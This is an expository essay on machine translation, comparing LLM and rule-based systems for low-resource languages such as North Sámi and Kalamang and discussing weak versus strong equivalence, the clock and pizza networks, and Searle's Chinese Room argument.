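The Tencent team scored current models on 20 of the WMT26 language pairs, leaving out three small languages. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 92.6 out of 100, Qwen3.8-Max 91.3, GPT-6.1-Sol 89.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 89.2, all with the option to reason before answering. Microsoft's translation service got 66.5. The two judges were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and an older Qwen model, so there is little reason to trust the order at the top. A second scoring method with an unrelated judge also put DeepSeek and Qwen ahead of GPT and Claude, but by narrower margins. The gap between these models and Microsoft's service is much too large for favouritism to explain.

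The conference programme, as reproduced in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, gives Wayfinder's subtitle as "An Agentic Ensemble-and-Postcheck System", and several other entries are presented as teams of agents or as sequences of translating and revising. The multi-stage pipeline has come back, with LLMs as the stages. These stages exchange ordinary text, and a later stage can reverse an earlier one's decisions, which Apertium's modules mostly cannot do. This suggests that the old pipeline's weakness was its irreversible decisions more than its number of stages. The same programme lists one traditional pipeline, an Apertium system for Northern Sámi and English by Flammie Pirinen.

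### How well the causes are established

Three of the proposed causes have good experimental support. Networks with access to the whole sentence scored nine BLEU points higher than otherwise similar networks without it, and the errors that Bentivogli and colleagues counted fell most where that access should matter. In Koehn and Knowles's experiment, which method did better depended on the amount of training text. Committing early to one analysis measurably worsened the results of a system that was not neural. The evidence for shared word vectors is fairly good, but Devlin and colleagues changed the vectors and the context together, so their result does not separate the two effects.

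Joint training and compounding errors are the most common explanations and the least well tested. Both are plausible, but the one comparison that comes close to isolating them, in speech translation, found the two approaches about equal. The cost of writing rules is well documented and probably explains a large part of the first takeover. No one has run the experiment that would settle the question, in which rule writers and statisticians get equal budgets for the same language pair and the results are judged by people rather than by BLEU, which would be unsuitable for this comparison.

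None of this is evidence that linguistic theory is false. A theory of German grammar consists of claims about which sentences are German and how their parts relate, for instance that *der Frau* in the sentence about the book is a dative and marks the receiver. A translation program adds a dictionary, an order of modules, a way to break ties and many shortcuts, any of which can make it fail even when the grammar is correct. Bar-Hillel's example is a failure of this kind, because even the best possible grammar of English would not include the size of a playpen.

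The network does not provide a rival account of the dative. It may have learned something that works like one, in which case its success would support the grammarians, or it may identify the receiver correctly in a different way. The experiments on translation quality cannot distinguish these possibilities, because they measure how good the output is, not the internal states that produced it.

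## Where written grammar rules still help

If neural translation took over mainly because translated text was plentiful, written rules should still be competitive where it is scarce. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) note in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* that most of the world's languages lack suitable text collections, while more than half have both a dictionary and a grammar. Linguists wrote those books for human readers, but developers can turn their contents into a program, as Apertium's developers do, or put the text straight into an LLM's prompt.

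### North Sámi to German in a hundred hours

North Sámi has about 25,700 speakers in Norway, Sweden and Finland. In *Building an Extremely Low Resource Language to High Resource Language Machine Translation*, Pirinen and Wiechetek (2022) estimate that at most some tens of thousands of aligned phrases are available, mainly from the menus and messages of Linux software. They thought this was too little to reasonably train a neural network, so they built an Apertium system instead in about 100 hours.

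They contributed a bilingual dictionary of 4,340 entries and 17 transfer rules. Such rules have to handle questions like *Boadát go dál?*, which consists of "come" with an ending for "you", a question particle, and "now". The German is *Kommst du jetzt?*, so the program must add the pronoun *du*, drop the particle and use word order to mark the question. North Sámi verbs also have a dual form for two people and German verbs do not, so another rule replaces "dual" with "plural". This one-line rule covers every verb in the dictionary, including those that no one has ever translated into German from the dual. A network that learns from examples would need enough duals in its training data to learn the pattern.

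To test the system, Pirinen and Wiechetek ran it on 300 random paragraphs of Sámi text, and a native speaker of German corrected the output. They then calculated the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted to reach the corrected text, and N is that text's length. The result was 77%, which is very high. One of their examples means roughly "So the pupils can meet other Sámi speakers and learn a little about the traditional Sámi livelihoods." The program's German began *So können die Schüler treffen andere*, with the verb *treffen* ("meet") too early. Further on it had *um* ("around") where German needs *über* ("about"), since the Sámi word *birra* can mean either. By the formula, that sentence needs 10 edits for 16 words, an error rate of 63%, yet a German reader could probably work out the subject. The measure also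 treats a wrong article as being as bad as a wrong noun. Pirinen and Wiechetek considered the system useful for getting the gist of a text, but not yet good enough to give translators drafts to correct.

The figure of 100 hours leaves out most of the labour, because the system used existing disambiguation rules for Sámi and existing analysers with dictionaries of 154,557 Sámi and 100,390 German entries. Developers starting on a language with no such tools would need far longer. Even with these tools, the bilingual dictionary missed about 12% of the words in the test text, including specialised terms such as "attorney general".

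Neural methods have also become more practical for such languages since 2022. Sälevä and Lignos (2026), in *How multilingual are multilingual LLMs?*, found that mainstream multilingual LLMs were unsuitable for translating between Northern Sámi and Finnish without adaptation, but that relatively small amounts of translated text improved results considerably in both directions. Izmailova, Sorokin and Grashchenkov (2026), in *Adapting Multilingual NMT to Language Isolates*, worked on a smaller language, Nivkh, which is spoken in the Russian Far East and has fewer than 100 fluent speakers and no known relatives. They used about 9,500 sentence pairs to adapt NLLB-200, a network that Meta had already trained on some 200 other languages. The adapted network scored between 18 and 19 BLEU from Russian into Nivkh.

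That score is modest, but Koehn and Knowles's 2017 network scored only 1.6 with what was probably a larger collection. The later network had a head start from the other languages in its training. Scarce text therefore still hurts neural systems, but a developer now has to consider both how much text exists for the new language and how much the network can carry over from others. Pirinen and Wiechetek's estimate that machine learning needs perhaps several million translated sentences no longer holds for a network already trained on other languages.

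### Rules attached to an LLM

Dictionaries and rules can also work alongside an LLM. Jared Coleman and colleagues introduced this design in 2024 for Owens Valley Paiute, an Indigenous language of California with almost no published text. The LLM breaks an English sentence into simple statements in a fixed format, and hand-written rules turn each statement into Paiute. The LLM handles the variety of English phrasing, which is hard to cover with rules, and it needs no knowledge of Paiute.

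In *Comparing LLM-Based Translation Approaches for Extremely Low-Resource Languages*, Coleman, Rosales and colleagues (2026) tested a new version, the Pipeline translator, against four alternatives on 150 English sentences. One alternative, Builder, also combined an LLM with rules. The other three used instructions to the LLM, material retrieved for each sentence, or further training. The Pipeline translator consistently gave the best overall results.

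The system's developers ran the comparison and selected the sentences, so the evidence is encouraging but not independent. The design also suits translation out of English better than translation into it, because a model that is good at English gives the rules tidy input. A translation can also be grammatical but incomplete if content was lost when the sentence was converted to the fixed format. Coleman and colleagues argue that translation for endangered languages should be tested for grammaticality and preserved meaning rather than overlap with a reference translation, because mistranslation can be especially harmful for those languages. Pirinen and Wiechetek chose to translate out of Sámi partly because of a similar concern that large amounts of poor machine-made Sámi could outweigh what people have written.

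WMT took up the opposite direction in 2026. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) includes new language pairs from English into Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian, the last two being small languages of northern Italy. According to its subtitle, Pirinen's Apertium entry came from "crossing dictionaries and translating rules". Crossing joins two dictionaries through a language they share. It is quick but can create false pairs. For example, crossing through German would make "castle" and "lock" translations of each other, because *Schloss* means both.

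A second entry, Grammatist, by Samuel Frontull and colleagues, is an LLM agent that uses explicit linguistic knowledge. Machine Translate reproduces the programme, which lists both papers without scores. Researchers were therefore still entering systems that used written grammar in the main competition in 2026, but the programme doesn't show how well those systems did.

### A grammar book in the prompt

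Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave an LLM a grammar book instead of programming the rules. Their *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* uses Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with virtually no presence on the web, so an LLM can have learned very little of it in training. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the materials as a comprehensive grammar, a bilingual word list and 375 sentence pairs. Some models could not process the whole grammar at once, so the benchmark also supplies shorter extracts.

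The best LLM scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. These are chrF scores, which compare short sequences of characters:

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

P is the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output. The score gives partial credit for a correct stem with a wrong ending, which makes it fairer than BLEU to languages with many endings. The person scored higher than the LLM, which suggests that the materials contain more usable information than the LLM extracted. However, Aycock and colleagues object that the person may have kept learning from the test sentences. There were only 50 test sentences in each direction, all short and easy.

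Their main objection was that a grammar book contains two kinds of material. The Kalamang grammar runs to about 500 pages and explains the language in prose, but it also has over a thousand translated examples with glosses, which are labels under each part of a word. One example begins like this, with the labels spelled out:

```
bal    se        sor=at         na
dog    already   fish=OBJECT    consume
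```

An LLM that translates "fish" correctly as an object might have used an explanation of the ending *=at*, or it might have imitated similar examples. Aycock and colleagues therefore separated the book by hand into its examples (with some word pairs) and its explanations, and gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They combined the two sets of test sentences into one of 100 and scored the translations with chrF++, a version of chrF that partly reflects word order because it also counts single words and pairs of adjacent words.

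| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Book's explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Book's examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples rearranged, with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Examples rearranged, without glosses | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| A few similar examples for each word | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples alone, less than a fifth of the book's text, worked as well as the whole book for translating into English. For translating into Kalamang, the model scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples in their original form, but only 0.7 points higher once each example had a regular layout. With the explanations alone, the model scored twice as high as it did with no material, but still lower than with a plain word list.

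Aycock and colleagues attribute what remains of the book's advantage to vocabulary. They fitted a straight line relating each score to the share of the test sentences' distinct words that appeared in the prompt, and every type of prompt fell within the line's 95% confidence interval. The explanations also contain Kalamang words, so they would raise the score a little even if the model did not use the grammar. With 100 test sentences and few prompts, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the explanations, but they do not provide the large benefit that the original benchmark seemed to show.

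The glosses complicate this conclusion. They are a linguist's analysis of each sentence, and they improved translation into Kalamang by 7.1 points. With them, the score of Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from 7.3 to 20.3. Some of the improvement must again come from vocabulary, since a gloss translates each stem, but it also marks which piece of the word shows the object. In 2016, Sennrich and Haddow's grammatical tags helped a neural translator in a comparable way. A network seems to use grammar more easily when it is attached to the words it describes than when it is explained in a chapter of prose.

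Experiments on two better-known languages support the same conclusion. For translation into Guarani, Gemini scored 26.6 with no material, 25.8 with a grammar's examples, 22.2 with the whole grammar and 19.3 with the explanations alone. Gemini had already learned some Guarani in training, and tens of thousands of words of linguistic description evidently made its translations worse. For Nepali, the choice of material made almost no difference. In another test on Kalamang, Aycock and colleagues trained a small version of NLLB on the book's examples for about an hour. It matched Gemini with the whole book when translating into Kalamang, scoring 34.2, but was clearly worse into English, at 28.6.

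*Context Volume Drives Performance* (Setiawan, Merx and Lau, 2026) also found that more examples improved translation. It studied Dhao, an Indonesian language whose only digital text was the New Testament. A neural system trained on that text scored 36.2 chrF++ on similar material but 27.1 on the Old Testament. Having an LLM revise the drafts using retrieved examples raised the Old Testament score to 35.2, and the number of examples mattered more than how they were found.

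### Following a rule and reading one

In Apertium, a written grammar rule is part of the program and applies whenever its pattern matches and no other rule takes precedence. An LLM receives the grammar g as text before the sentence x, so the probability of each next token becomes p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, g). The explanation of *=at* can raise the probability of the right ending, but the LLM's design doesn't guarantee that it will apply the rule the way the person in John Searle's Chinese Room applies the instructions in his rule book.

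That leaves open whether the weakness lies in translation or in how LLMs use grammar generally. Aycock and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini to write the glosses for Kalamang sentences, a task that directly requires grammatical analysis. Gemini labelled 21.0% of the word parts correctly with the explanations alone, 40.1% with the whole book, and 45.4% with the examples alone. Adding a compact list of the language's grammatical features, such as word order, to the examples raised this to 46.1%. They take this as a sign that LLMs can use grammar in a suitable form, but the test had only 447 words, so the last gain is only a few labels. The examples and feature list together also gave the best results, by up to three percentage points, when the model had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one.

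Better evidence that LLMs can learn from stated rules comes from invented languages. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) used cryptographic methods to generate languages from Latin and French, then tested whether LLMs could translate them from grammar-book explanations. The LLMs showed a measurable ability to do so, which declined as the grammar became more complex. Further training on worked chains of reasoning improved it significantly. These results contradict the strongest reading of the Kalamang result, that explanations are useless to an LLM. They fit a weaker reading, that a model can apply a simple rule but struggles to use the several hundred pages of a real grammar.

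Training may shift that limit. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual...* (2026) compares two ways of training models to translate with the help of material in the prompt. In its experiments, reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, improved translation of languages absent from the training, while supervised training, which has the model imitate given answers, fitted the training languages too closely. Gemini 1.5 Flash was also a small, inexpensive model even in 2024, and current LLMs are far more capable, so the Kalamang scores are a poor guide to how much a model could now get from the same book. But for a translation developer with a limited budget, it is still sensible to follow the advice Aycock and colleagues drew from those scores and collect more translated sentences before writing more description. Where hardly any sentences exist, a program that applies the rules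 remains a reasonable choice.

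## What identical inputs and outputs leave undetermined

Suppose a system translates every German dative in a test set correctly. An observer might conclude that it will translate all other datives correctly, that it uses the same algorithm as the rule-based pipeline, which checks the article against the noun, and that it understands who received the book in a sentence about giving someone a book. The test results don't guarantee the first conclusion, and each later one can be false even if the one before it is true. A calculator and a schoolchild may get the same answer to every sum by different methods, and someone who knows every step the calculator takes can still ask whether it understands addition.

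Inferring a system's output from its algorithm is easier than inferring its algorithm from its output. An algorithm fixes the output for every input, so anyone who knows the algorithm can work out what the system will do with sentences nobody has tried. Neither inference depends on what counts as understanding, which is a separate dispute whose best-known argument is Searle's Chinese Room.

### Finitely many answers fit many functions

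The philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who now works out 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" the person always meant another function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

By that function the answer should be 5, and the sums the person has done so far fit that function as well as they fit addition. Kripke asked what makes it true that the person meant plus. Testing a translator raises only the simpler point that many functions can fit the same test results. If there are N possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a tester has checked t of the inputs, then k^(N−t) functions agree with everything the tester has seen.

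Real systems have behaved a little like quus. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. A tester who used only lists of 30 letters would have concluded that GPT-4 could count.

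Testing still supports a limited conclusion. If a translator mistranslates a fraction ε of a population of sentences, the chance that it translates t randomly drawn sentences all correctly is (1 − ε)ᵗ. For ε = 0.001 and t = 3,000 this is about 0.05, so 3,000 sentences without an error make an error rate above one in a thousand unlikely. This applies only to the population sampled. Success on short news items is weak evidence that the translator can handle a contract with hundred-word clauses. Even a very long run without errors doesn't rule out a rare exception.

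### What a bound on internal states changes

Edward Moore gave the problem a mathematical form in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of internal states. At each step a machine receives an input symbol, and that symbol and the current state determine the next state. The machine's output depends on its state. The experimenter chooses the inputs and watches the outputs but cannot look inside. Moore's opening, which Phillips quotes in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, excludes random elements.

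Moore proved that for any such machine and any experiment on it, other machines would have given the same results but could be distinguished from the original by some further experiment. For example, a tester might press a button that alternately turns a lamp on and off. After a thousand presses, the tester cannot rule out a device that alternates for exactly a thousand presses and then stays off permanently.

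A device like that needs about a thousand internal states to keep track of the presses, so knowing that a lamp has far fewer states rules it out. If two machines with at most n states each ever give different outputs, they do so on some input sequence shorter than 2n. A tester who knows that the lamp has at most ten states can therefore stop after twenty presses, because any device of that size that has alternated for that long will alternate forever.

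The limit is of little practical use for translation. The lamp has one input symbol, but a machine with m symbols has m^(2n−1) input sequences of length 2n − 1. A machine with ten states and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has about 10⁸⁵ such sequences. A neural translator has far more than ten states, since a single vector of 1,000 sixteen-bit numbers can take 2^16,000 values. The theorem also does not cover an LLM that picks its tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities.

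Even a usable bound on the number of states mostly helps identify the function. Suppose a second lamp counts presses in a cycle of four and lights up at one and three. It has four states and the ordinary lamp has two, but they go on and off together however often anyone presses. Knowing that the device has at most two states would rule out the counter, while a limit of ten would leave both possible. Moore also showed that if every state can be reached from every other, each set of indistinguishable machines has a single smallest member. An experimenter may be able to identify that smallest machine, but the device in the box could be a larger one.

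### Weak equivalence, strong equivalence and Marr's levels

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn would call the two lamps weakly equivalent, because they give the same output for every input. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with his notion of strong equivalence, which also requires the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, meaning the same basic operations. The basic operations must match because a list of steps means little until we know what counts as one step. "Multiply 12 by 15" is a single step on a machine with a multiplication circuit but a series of additions on a machine without one.

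David Marr, a computational neuroscientist, drew a related distinction in 1982 between three levels of analysis. As Ku and colleagues explain it, the computational level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures that approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns their physical form. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. Arithmetic explains why the total does not depend on the order in which goods are rung up, and the same explanation applies whether the register works in decimal or binary, and whether it is made of gears or transistors. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) applies these levels to language. In that paper, the hypothesis that a language processor builds syntax trees by parsing belongs to the algorithmic level.

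Richardson and colleagues treat weak equivalence as agreement at Marr's computational level and Pylyshyn's strong equivalence as agreement at the algorithmic level. Neither kind of equivalence requires the same hardware. Even weak equivalence requires agreement on every sentence, so it is not established when a rule-based program and a neural network give the same English for one German sentence, as in the example of the woman and the book.

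### Three programs for *aufhören*

The German verb *aufhören* means "to stop". In a main clause, its prefix *auf* separates and moves to the end, so "he stops" is *er hört auf*. Without the prefix, *hören* means "to hear". To translate *hört* correctly, a system must therefore determine whether a later *auf* belongs to it.

One program does this by parsing from the top down. It treats the input as a sentence, divides it into clauses, and fills the slots in each clause, including one at the end for a verb prefix. If *auf* fills that slot in the clause containing *hört*, the program chooses "stop". A much shorter program contains no grammar. It chooses "stop" if *auf* is the last word of the sentence and "hear" otherwise.

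| Sentence | Meaning | Top-down parser | Last-word program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warum hörte er auf? | Why did he stop? | stop | stop |
| Er hört auf, weil er müde ist. | He stops because he is tired. | stop | hear |
| Er hört den Wecker und steht auf. | He hears the alarm clock and gets up. | hear | stop |

The two programs would both score 100% on a test set of short questions. But they compute different functions, and a tester who adds a subordinate clause will see them disagree. In the last sentence, *auf* belongs to *aufstehen* ("to get up"), so the short program makes the opposite mistake.

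Networks do learn shortcuts of this sort. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, recall a 2018 experiment in which networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order instead of the rule they needed, which was based on sentence structure. In a later experiment with the same training data but a different training objective, language models learned the structural rule. The training examples were compatible with both rules, just as *Warum hörte er auf?* is compatible with both programs.

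A third program, a bottom-up parser, has the same grammar as the top-down parser and the same way of choosing when a sentence has several analyses, but it begins with the words. It joins neighbouring words into phrases and phrases into clauses, and records every unit the grammar allows in a table, until one unit covers the whole sentence. It looks in the prefix slot only after that. Halfway through a sentence, the two parsers are in different states. The top-down parser already has a clause with an empty slot waiting for a prefix, while the bottom-up parser has some finished phrases and no clause. But they find the same analyses, so they choose the same verb for every German sentence. They are weakly but not strongly equivalent, and no test suite can distinguish them by their translations.

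Their running times might distinguish them, since a top-down parser that backtracks repeatedly can be very slow on some sentences. Ku and colleagues list reaction times among the evidence psychologists use at the algorithmic level. However, running time is additional evidence, not part of the input-output function. It would also be less informative about a transformer, which does the same amount of arithmetic for any two translations with matching input and output lengths.

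### The clock and the pizza

It is easy to write two weakly equivalent programs by hand, but it takes an experiment to find out whether training produces such pairs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p. On a clock face, for example, p is 12, and 10 + 3 = 1. They used p = 59, which gives only 59² = 3,481 possible questions. A tester can therefore check a network on every question and doesn't have to infer how it behaves on untested ones.

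Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers around a circle. With w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number that the network settles on in training, the number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), and likewise for b. The clock algorithm then adds the two angles, which it does by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

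Finally it gives each candidate answer c the score

clock score = cos w(a + b − c)

which is highest when c is the correct answer. For 10 + 3 on a twelve-hour clock, 300° and 90° make 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or one o'clock.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead, and so works inside the circle. For 10 and 3 the midpoint lies in the direction of 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, it lies almost at the edge in the direction of 195°, exactly opposite. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network has to find the line and ignore which side the point is on. Doubling the angle achieves this, because 15° and 195° both lead to 30°. The network can double an angle t approximately by using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close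 to cos 2t. The resulting score is

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The additional factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The correct answer gets a score of 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, whereas the clock algorithm gives 1 for both. For 1 + 7 the midpoint is at the centre, so the method fails. With p = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but many nearly are. The networks therefore run the algorithm on several circles with different values of k, so that pairs with low scores on one circle get high scores on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

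They found the pizza pattern in transformers with attention fixed at a constant and the clock pattern in ordinary ones. In the constant-attention network they examined most closely, after they isolated a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. They also measured whether small changes to a's vector and b's vector affected the scores in the same way. The effects should match if the network adds the vectors, and generally should not if it multiplies their coordinates. The similarity was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the ordinary one. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and they did not work out in detail how the others solved the task.

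How much identical outputs leave undetermined depends on what counts as the output. Perfect implementations of the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition choose the same number but score the possible answers differently, so only someone who sees the scores can tell them apart. Similarly, two translation systems may choose identical words but assign them different probabilities.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed that the networks use different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe both as versions of one abstract procedure, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. Several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. Each circle in a network likewise narrows the answer to a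 group of candidates, and the circles together identify it. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs for breadth-first search that store their lists differently.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined hundreds of trained networks, along with a supposed clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The supposed clock network contained the same disc of midpoints as the pizza network, and the two designs were almost indistinguishable across the larger sample. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

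Part of this disagreement is about how to describe the algorithms. Multiplying coordinates and taking absolute values are different basic operations, so by Pylyshyn's standard the clock and pizza algorithms are not strongly equivalent, whatever abstract template they share. But whether any trained network multiplies in the way the clock algorithm requires is a factual question, and the later evidence counts against it. Zhong and colleagues' result is therefore a less certain example of training producing two algorithms than it seemed in 2023.

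A better example comes from Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* They trained language models to work out the final order of a few objects after a series of rearrangements. The models consistently learned one of two methods. In one, the network combines neighbouring rearrangements, then combines the results, and so on, so eight rearrangements take three rounds instead of seven successive steps. In the other, it first determines whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which for five objects cuts the possible orders from 120 to 60, and then uses a similar combining process to find the right one. Li and colleagues identified the methods by reading the models' internal states and replacing some of them to see whether the answer changed.

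Chance largely determined which method a model learned, though an intermediate training task could push it towards either. Models that learned different methods matched on familiar lengths but sometimes performed very differently on longer sequences, so they resemble the top-down parser and the last-word program more than they resemble the two parsers. Experiments on trained networks can confirm weak equivalence in the strict sense, meaning agreement on every possible input, only for tasks as small as modular addition.

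### Grades of equivalence in the papers of 2026

Several papers from 2026 apply Pylyshyn's and Marr's distinctions to language models, and much of the argument concerns Centaur. Binz and colleagues made this model in 2025 by fine-tuning an LLM on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices better than models designed for individual tasks, and its developers see it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

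*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026) rejects that claim with a thought experiment. Its demon, named after Zenon Pylyshyn, can perfectly describe any task, including the agent's procedure, and can tell whether two descriptions are identical. Given Centaur's version of a gambling experiment, the demon writes that the model takes in a series of tokens, passes them through its network and returns the most probable next token. It would write the same for every other experiment, so the descriptions match in all 12,720 pairs of experiments. On this view, Centaur did not do the 160 experiments that people did, but continued a story about somebody in an experiment 160 times.

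The argument relies on a very coarse description of Centaur's procedure. "Passes the tokens through its network" is true of every input, but the computation inside could still differ a good deal between a gambling task and a memory task. By the argument's reasoning, an LLM that translates German and adds numbers is performing a single task. The demon's description leaves out whether the LLM uses the same internal steps for both, which someone interested in its mechanism would want to know.

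Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call the more general error the "ascription fallacy". Someone commits it by observing that a machine performs like a person and then explaining the machine with the theory that explains the person. To support this point, they tested other language models on a standard learning task. These models had no special training on the task and received only information about its structure, yet they fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for any mechanism specific to Centaur.

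They recommend a graded scale rather than full strong equivalence, arguing that a model constrained only by its outputs explains little and a model with every constraint would be a copy of the person. The scale considers how far a system's structure is constrained to resemble the human one, how general the system is, and how closely its performance matches a person's.

Richardson and colleagues also propose an intermediate standard. They rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard equivalence" and set it aside, because a transformer is unlikely to run the same algorithm as a brain and doesn't have to. They then use "strong equivalence" for a match on seven features of problem-solving, such as trying and revising, carrying earlier attempts forward, and responding to resistance from the material. In support, they cite an experiment by Rmus and colleagues with thirty cognitive tasks, in which measures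 of process distinguished people from AI agents even on tasks where both performed equally well.

That experiment shows that behaviour contains more information than the final answers, much as the scores in modular addition contain more than the chosen number. But the seven features are too coarse to answer the question about *aufhören*. Two translation agents that both draft, check and revise could match on all seven features even if one parses the clause and the other looks at the last word.

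In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) keep Marr's levels but propose a different experiment. They write that a model may match people at the computational level while using different representations and procedures at the algorithmic level, so a single model that fits human data shows at most that such a fit is possible. They advise finding out which features the fit depends on, either by comparing models that differ in a known respect, such as design or training, or by removing a component. In translation, this would mean testing which changes to a network destroy its handling of separated verbs, as well as measuring how often it gets them right.

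Linguists have made the same point against using language models to study human language. Futrell and Mahowald, who defend that use, report that Resnik, in one commentary, and Nair and Phillips, in another, used Marr's levels of analysis to argue that matching people at the computational level does not by itself justify conclusions about how people process sentences. Futrell and Mahowald agree that language models do not replace linguistic theories. But they reply that researchers do not have to infer a model's internal structure from its sentences alone, because they can read and alter its internal states, and have found hierarchical structure by doing so.

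## The Chinese Room argument and machine translators

Suppose researchers traced every step by which a translation network turns *Ich habe der Frau das Buch gegeben* into "I have given the woman the book". They could explain how it identifies the woman as the receiver, but they might still disagree about whether it understands the sentence. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) argued that no algorithm they found could show that it does. His Chinese Room argument is the best-known objection to inferring understanding from an algorithm.

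### Searle's argument

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) disputed claims about software that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The software could infer, without being told, that he didn't eat it. Some people concluded that the machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how humans understand stories. Searle called this view "strong AI". He had no objection to weak AI, which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind.

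John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large supply of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. Using a rule book in English, he identifies the characters that come in by shape alone and looks up which characters to send out. The people outside are passing in stories and questions, and the answers they get back are as good as a native speaker's. They also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those equally well. He understands the English stories but not the Chinese ones.

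The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the core of this to three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Premise 1 covers every system that could run the program, so one system that runs the program without understanding is enough to refute the premise. Improving the program doesn't answer this objection, because Searle can imagine himself running the improved version and still not understanding Chinese.

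Ten years later, Searle (1990) published a more general version of the argument, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, in *Scientific American*. It rests on three axioms. The first is that programs are formal, meaning that they handle symbols without reference to what the symbols mean. The second is that minds have contents, so that a thought about an election is about the election. The third is that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, meaning that handling symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning. It follows that running a program is not enough for having a mind. Searle uses the Chinese Room to support the third axiom, which most of his critics reject.

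Searle argued in 1980 that a person could follow any formal principles and still understand nothing. If Chinese speakers have an algorithm in their heads, someone could write it in the rule book, and Searle could follow it and still not understand Chinese. So on his view, even strong equivalence to a person would not guarantee understanding. Two systems can also behave identically but work differently, like the top-down and bottom-up parsers that both translate *aufhören* correctly, but Searle wrote that this "is not the point at all" of his argument.

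Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who helped develop the computational theory of mind, disputed this in 1991. He argued that in a real implementation each symbol must cause the next one directly, with no one in between to read the rules. On this view, the man in the room is not strongly equivalent to a Chinese speaker's brain, so his failure to understand Chinese proves nothing about a system that is strongly equivalent. Searle replied that, on Fodor's account, the man fails to carry out the program precisely because he set out to carry it out, and he thought this was perhaps the most desperate criticism he had met.

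Searle thought that brains are machines, and he never argued that machines cannot think. By 1990 he regarded it as an open question whether people could build a thinking system from other materials. Even if no program is sufficient for understanding, a particular computer might still understand, because something besides its program might produce understanding. Searle considered whether a computer could give off consciousness the way it gives off heat and a humming noise. He thought this was scientifically out of the question but acknowledged that the Chinese Room argument was not supposed to refute it.

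A rule-based translator closely resembles the Chinese Room. Apertium's modules match forms and apply written rules, which a person could do by hand. The program labels *der Frau* as dative, but it uses only the form of that label, not the meaning it has for the developer. If a developer changed "dative" to "tag 17" throughout the dictionaries and rules, every translation would stay the same.

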